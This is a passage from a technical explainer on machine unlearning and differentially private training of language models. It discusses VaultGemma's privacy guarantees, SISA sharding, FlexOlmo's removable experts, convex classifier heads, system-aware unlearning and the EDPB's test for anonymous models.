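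A theorem supports a claim about a deployed model to the extent that the procedure enforces the theorem's assumptions. In *AI model disgorgement*, Achille, Kearns and colleagues (2024) similarly distinguish structural methods, whose guarantee follows from how the developer built the model, from methods whose success has to be measured. They put differential privacy in the second group, although its proof relies only on clipping and noise, which a program can enforce.

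Every guarantee below covers only the records listed in the forget set. No program can ensure that this list is complete, so someone has to find all the copies of those records.

### Training with differential privacy from the start

Google released VaultGemma, a language model with a billion parameters, in September 2025. Sinha and McKenna called it the most capable model trained from scratch with differential privacy in Google's announcement, *VaultGemma* (2025). The VaultGemma Team's technical report, also titled *VaultGemma* (2025), gives the details.

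Training took 100,000 steps. Each step drew about 518,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens, shortened any sequence's gradient that was longer than a fixed length $C$ to $C$, and summed the gradients. It then added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of about $0.61C$ to each coordinate of the sum and divided the result by the number of sequences. One sequence can change the sum by at most $C$, so the noise only has to mask a change of that size. After the division, the whole noise vector has a length of about $0.04C$, even with a billion parameters, which is small enough for training to tolerate. Noise that had to mask the distance between two complete models would overwhelm a network of this size.

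The resulting guarantee is ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence, relative to the same training run with that sequence blanked out. If someone asks Google to delete one sequence, the existing model already satisfies the (ε, δ) inequalities without an unlearning step. Bourtoule and colleagues object that differential privacy cannot replace unlearning, because every record still contributes something whenever ε is above zero. That is a good argument for exact unlearning, but it counts equally against every approximate certificate.

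A sequence is not a document or a person. The program packs short documents together and splits long ones, and the team sampled some documents up to seven times. Repeated sequences count as separate units. To cover $k$ sequences at once, the general rule multiplies ε by $k$ and raises δ to

$$\delta_k=\delta\,\frac{e^{k\varepsilon}-1}{e^{\varepsilon}-1}.$$

Suppose a model trained without a certain fact would state it with 1% probability. If the fact was in one training sequence, the guarantee allows a probability of up to 7.4%. The limit rises to 55% with two sequences and 99.75% with three.

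The guarantee holds for more repetitions when the secret is practically impossible to guess. If a random 20-digit number appears in one training sequence, the probability that VaultGemma reproduces it is at most about 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. The limit rises to about 0.002% for seven sequences and 0.8% for ten, and the guarantee gives no limit for 13 or more. These are worst-case figures, and a direct analysis of repeated text might give lower limits.

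Even for single sequences, δ is less strict than it looks. If the packed data contain 13 trillion tokens, the size the team gives for the data set, they form about 12.7 billion sequences. A procedure that published one of them at random and revealed nothing else would have ε = 0 and a δ of about 8 × 10⁻¹¹, which is within VaultGemma's limits. Gaussian noise does not fail in this way, but the published ε and δ alone do not rule out such a failure.

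The team also tested for memorisation by giving the model 50 tokens from each of about a million training passages and checking whether it continued with the next 50. They found no matches, even when they allowed small differences, while every Gemma model trained without differential privacy produced some. The result is encouraging, but it covers only one kind of attack.

The table compares VaultGemma's scores with those of Gemma 3 1B, a Google model of about the same size trained without differential privacy, and GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019.

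| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science questions) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

The team conclude that private training now produces models about as useful as non-private ones from roughly five years earlier. Part of VaultGemma's gap to Gemma 3 comes from using the older Gemma 2 training recipe. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) reports a similar ordering for factual accuracy, measured as the share of statements in an answer that a reference source supports. On questions about artificial intelligence, VaultGemma averaged 43.2%, compared with 51.9% for Gemma 3 1B and 27.7% for GPT-2. On science questions, VaultGemma averaged 39.5%, barely above GPT-2's 39.1%.

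Achille and colleagues expect the loss to fall mainly on rare subjects and under-represented groups, because a few records cannot influence a differentially private model much. Applying differential privacy only during fine-tuning takes less compute, but the VaultGemma Team warns that it leaves the pretraining data unprotected and can create a false sense of security.

### Separate models and removable experts

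Separating the data gives a stronger guarantee than adding noise. In SISA, the sharded training described at the start, a deleted record's gradient never reached the other shards' models, so ε and δ are both zero for any list of deleted records. This argument doesn't depend on convexity or the number of parameters.

Sharding saves less retraining as more deletion requests are handled together. With 20 shards, eight random requests affect about 7 shards on average, and 60 affect about 19, so the developer retrains nearly everything. Bourtoule and colleagues found that sharding saves time only while there are fewer than three requests per shard. They also divide each shard into slices and save a checkpoint before adding each slice. Retraining can then start from the last checkpoint before the deleted record was added, which saves some work regardless of the number of requests.

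SISA assumes that people's deletion requests don't depend on predictions that reveal how records were randomly assigned to shards. Gupta and colleagues showed that exactness fails when they do. A developer could avoid this by assigning each record according to a fixed public rule, such as a hash of its text, and making the rest of training reproducible. Retraining would then give the same shards and the same models, whatever prompted the request. Hashing the text would also put identical copies in the same shard.

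*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025), a language model, applies the same principle to whole data sets. It is a *mixture of experts*, a network in which a router chooses among several sub-networks, called experts, for each token. The team first trained a 7-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens of public text. Each data owner can then train an expert on private data alongside a frozen copy of the public model. The router has a separate vector for each expert, and training adjusts that vector using only that owner's data. To withdraw a data set, the developer deletes its expert and its vector.

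Shi and colleagues say this guarantees complete removal. They are right about the basic version, as long as no other part of the model was trained on the same text. However, the method can only remove a whole data set at a time. Removing one document means retraining the expert that was trained on it. That expert's original training used 50 billion tokens, a twentieth of the number used to train the public model.

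Achille and colleagues had warned that shards organised by subject produce one-sided models that combine badly. The experts were one-sided. The code expert alone averaged 30.7 across 31 tasks, compared with 42.4 for the public model. Yet the public model and seven experts together reached 52.4. In a smaller comparison with four data sets, the modular model averaged 47.8, while a network trained jointly on all the data using twice the computation reached 51.5. Deleting the news expert made the model worse at writing news but hardly affected other tasks.

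The best-scoring version does not quite satisfy the claim of complete removal. It includes an optional step in which each owner trains a classifier to find public documents resembling the private ones, and the developer tunes all the router vectors on these documents. The private data determined which documents the classifier selected, so deleting one expert leaves a trace in the other vectors. Skipping the step makes removal exact but lowers the average score from 52.4 to 51.3. Alternatively, the developer can repeat the tuning after each removal.

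Exact removal also does not reduce extraction to zero. Shi and colleagues gave several models the openings of 10,000 mathematical documents and counted how many documents each model completed almost word for word. The model with the mathematics expert completed 0.7%, and the public model, which had not trained on that data, completed 0.1%. The researchers attribute these completions to openings with only one likely continuation.

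### A convex head on frozen features

Convexity is an assumption for a whole network, but a developer can enforce it in the last layer by freezing the rest of the network and training a logistic regression on its internal outputs, called *features*. The loss is then convex in the weights of this final layer, or *head*, regardless of what the frozen part computes.

The constants follow from the design too. For a two-class head, suppose the program shortens every feature vector to a length of at most 1 and adds the penalty $\frac{0.01}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$. Each record's gradient, excluding the penalty, then has a length of at most 1, and the curvature is between 0.01 and 0.26 in every direction. The penalty is the same for the forget and retain sets, so only the difference between their average gradients separates the trained head from the retrained one. If $r$ is the forget set's share of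 the records, the distance between the two heads is at most $2r/0.01$, or 0.2 when the forget set is one record in a thousand.

With 1,000 features, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001, the noise needed to hide this distance has a length of about 61. About 164 gradient steps on the retained records reduce the required length to 0.1. These steps take little compute because the frozen network computes each record's features only once. If the original training stopped early, the developer has to add the correction for the leftover gradient, which is the certificate's only measured quantity and can be measured exactly.

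An even simpler head stores the average feature vector of each class and assigns a new input to the class with the nearest average. Deleting a record means subtracting its share from one average, as in the one-number model, so unlearning is exact and immediate. Achille and colleagues describe such a method and note that it is less accurate.

Developers can also place small trainable modules, called *adapters*, inside a frozen network and train one for each group of records. The loss is generally not convex in the adapters, but deletion is still exact because each record affects only its own group's adapter. Achille and colleagues cite a system that spreads records over many shards in this way. It handles a deletion request with as little as 0.3% of the computation of full retraining, but has a higher error rate.

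As with any frozen network, these guarantees hold only if the frozen part was never trained on the forgotten records. Achille and colleagues recommend training it on core data that nobody is likely to ask to remove, such as synthetic data.

### Protecting only what the system stores

Researchers can ask for a weaker guarantee instead of enforcing stronger assumptions. *System-Aware Unlearning Algorithms* (Lu, Sekhari and Sridharan, 2025) argues that the usual definition defends against an unrealistic attacker who knows all the retained records. The paper instead considers an attacker who breaks in after the deletion and sees everything the system still stores, including the model.

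Write $I(D,D_f)$ for everything stored after training on $D$ and deleting $D_f$. *System-aware unlearning* requires a subset $D'$ of the training data, fixed before any requests, such that for every forget set the distribution of

$$I(D,D_f)\quad\text{is within }(\varepsilon,\delta)\text{ of that of}\quad I(D'\setminus D_f,\varnothing).$$

The comparison is with a system that only ever had the records in $D'$. If the model depends on a small part of the data and the system discards the rest, most deletion requests need no work.

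Lu and colleagues cite a proof that exact unlearning for linear classifiers, under the usual definition, requires storing the entire data set. Their algorithm keeps a record only if earlier records leave the classifier uncertain about inputs in that record's direction. On 249,215 shopping records, it stored 13.1% of the data and handled 80,000 deletions in 58 seconds, compared with 579 seconds for retraining and 1,174 for SISA. Its accuracy was comparable to retraining.

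System-aware unlearning is stricter than the usual definition in one respect, because it covers everything the developer keeps. The usual definition covers only the released model, a gap that Chourasia and Shah exploited with their hidden state.

But it can also permit a leak that retraining would prevent. A support vector machine puts the boundary between two classes halfway between their nearest records, and Lu and colleagues use it as an example of a model that needs only those records. Suppose one class has a record at 0, and the other has one record at 6 and a second at either 4 or 8. The owner of the second record asks for its deletion.

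| Deleted record | Stored before deletion | Stored after deletion | Boundary after full retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 and 4 | 0 | 3 |
| 8 | 0 and 6 | 0 and 6 | 3 |

Both rows satisfy the system-aware definition with ε = δ = 0. But the person whose record is 6 knows it was in the training data, so if it is missing from the store, they can infer that the deleted record was closer to the boundary. After full retraining, the boundary is at 3 in both cases, so it reveals nothing about the deleted record.

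Lu and colleagues present a theorem that seems to rule this out, stating that the records still stored after a deletion reveal no more about the deleted ones than all the retained records do. The proof assumes that the split of retained records into stored and discarded ones carries no information. In the example, the deleted record determines that split, so the theorem is false as stated. Their algorithm for linear classifiers has the same weakness, since it may have discarded a retained record whose direction the deleted one already covered.

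Whether the weaker definition is an improvement or just avoids the problem therefore depends on who might attack. It suits a company that verifiably discards unused data and worries about thieves who know nothing else about the data set. It suits personal data poorly, because everyone in the data set knows at least their own record. A developer who relies on it must make an assumption about what other people know instead of one about the loss.

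### What regulators ask and what developers claim

The GDPR's right to erasure, in Article 17, applies only under certain conditions and contains no ε or comparison with a retrained model. In *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, addressed the related question of when a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous. This matters because the Board considers that the GDPR does not apply to running a model if this involves no personal data.

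A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting training subjects' personal data from it, and of obtaining such data through queries, intentionally or not, is "insignificant". This must hold for every person in the data, taking into account all the means someone is reasonably likely to use. National authorities decide case by case, and they may expect more testing of a model that anyone can download than of one that only employees can use. The Board lists differential privacy among the measures that count in a developer's favour, but having or lacking any one of these measures does not by itself decide whether a model is anonymous.

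The regulators' test concerns how likely the model is to reveal something, while a certificate compares that probability with the retrained model's. For a random number found nowhere else, the retrained model's probability is almost zero, so a small δ supports a claim of anonymity. For the woman whose address remains on two other pages, the retrained model's probability was 70%, so even perfect unlearning of her blog page would leave a model that fails the test. A model could also pass without any unlearning if nobody could realistically obtain the data from it. The certificate covers attackers with unlimited time and computing power, whereas the Board takes cost, time and available technology into account.

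A regulator can also order retraining. The law firm CMS, in *EDPB Opinion 28/2024*, lists it among the measures that authorities might take when a developer has broken the law while building a model, along with fines, temporary limits on processing, and erasure of some or all of the data set. Certified unlearning approximates retraining, but someone would still have to decide how small ε must be.

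Developers can claim more than their theorems prove. Google DeepMind's product page for VaultGemma gives the values of ε and δ and the unit they apply to. It also states that the training method prevents memorisation and leaks of training examples, and that it "helps ensure privacy compliance". The theorem limits the influence of one sequence but does not prevent every leak. A person's data may also be in many sequences. Google's claim concerns private training, and Shi and colleagues' claim for FlexOlmo concerns separated data. Neither relies on certified unlearning of a finished model.

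A claim that outsiders can assess needs to name the unit, the reference model, ε and δ, and the assumptions. For the classifier head above, a hospital could write:

> This request covers 1,000 of the million patient records that we used to train the final layer. The probability that the released layer has any given property is at most 1.65 times the probability for a layer trained on the other records with the same added noise, plus 0.00001. The same limit holds with the two layers exchanged (ε = 0.5, δ = 0.00001). These limits hold if the frozen network never trained on these records or on anything derived from them, if our program limited the features, applied the penalty and drew the noise as published, and if this is the first deletion request.
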